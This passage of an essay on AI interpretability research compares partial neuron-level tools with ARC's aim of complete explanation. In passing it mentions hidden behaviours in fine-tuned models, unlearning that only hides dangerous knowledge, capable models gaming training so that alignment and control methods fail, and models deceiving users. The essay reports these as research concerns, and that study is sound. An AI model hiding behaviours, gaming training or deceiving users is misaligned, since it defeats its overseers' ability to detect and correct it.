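Tools that explain only part of a model can already be useful to developers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Tests using the neurons suggested that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge hide it without removing it.

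Even a tool that explains most of a model's computation may miss the part that matters, so finding no problem proves little. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but argues that helping with the systems that come before it would justify the investment.

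Supporters of complete explanation worry that existing methods for alignment and control could break down as AI becomes more capable. *Returning to ARC* puts the chance of this happening before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%. Many of these methods try to shape what a model learns in training, and they could all fail together if very capable models learn to game training however developers set it up. Hilton argues that the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. Explaining a model with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can explain one with billions.

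That is a good argument for continuing ARC's research, but it gives developers nothing to use on the models they have. Partial tools are the better choice for investigating a particular incident, because investigators can test a suspected cause by changing the model's activations and running it again. Partial tools are not enough to show that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour, and the complete method doesn't yet work on a model with 432 weights.

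A narrower question might be easier to answer completely. Hilton lists estimating very low probabilities as one use for mechanistic estimates, so a researcher could try to estimate how often a model takes one specified harmful action and ignore how it handles grammar or geography. It is unclear how much work this would save, because an action such as deceiving a user depends on the model's knowledge of language, people and the situation, and the estimate might have to account for most of that knowledge.
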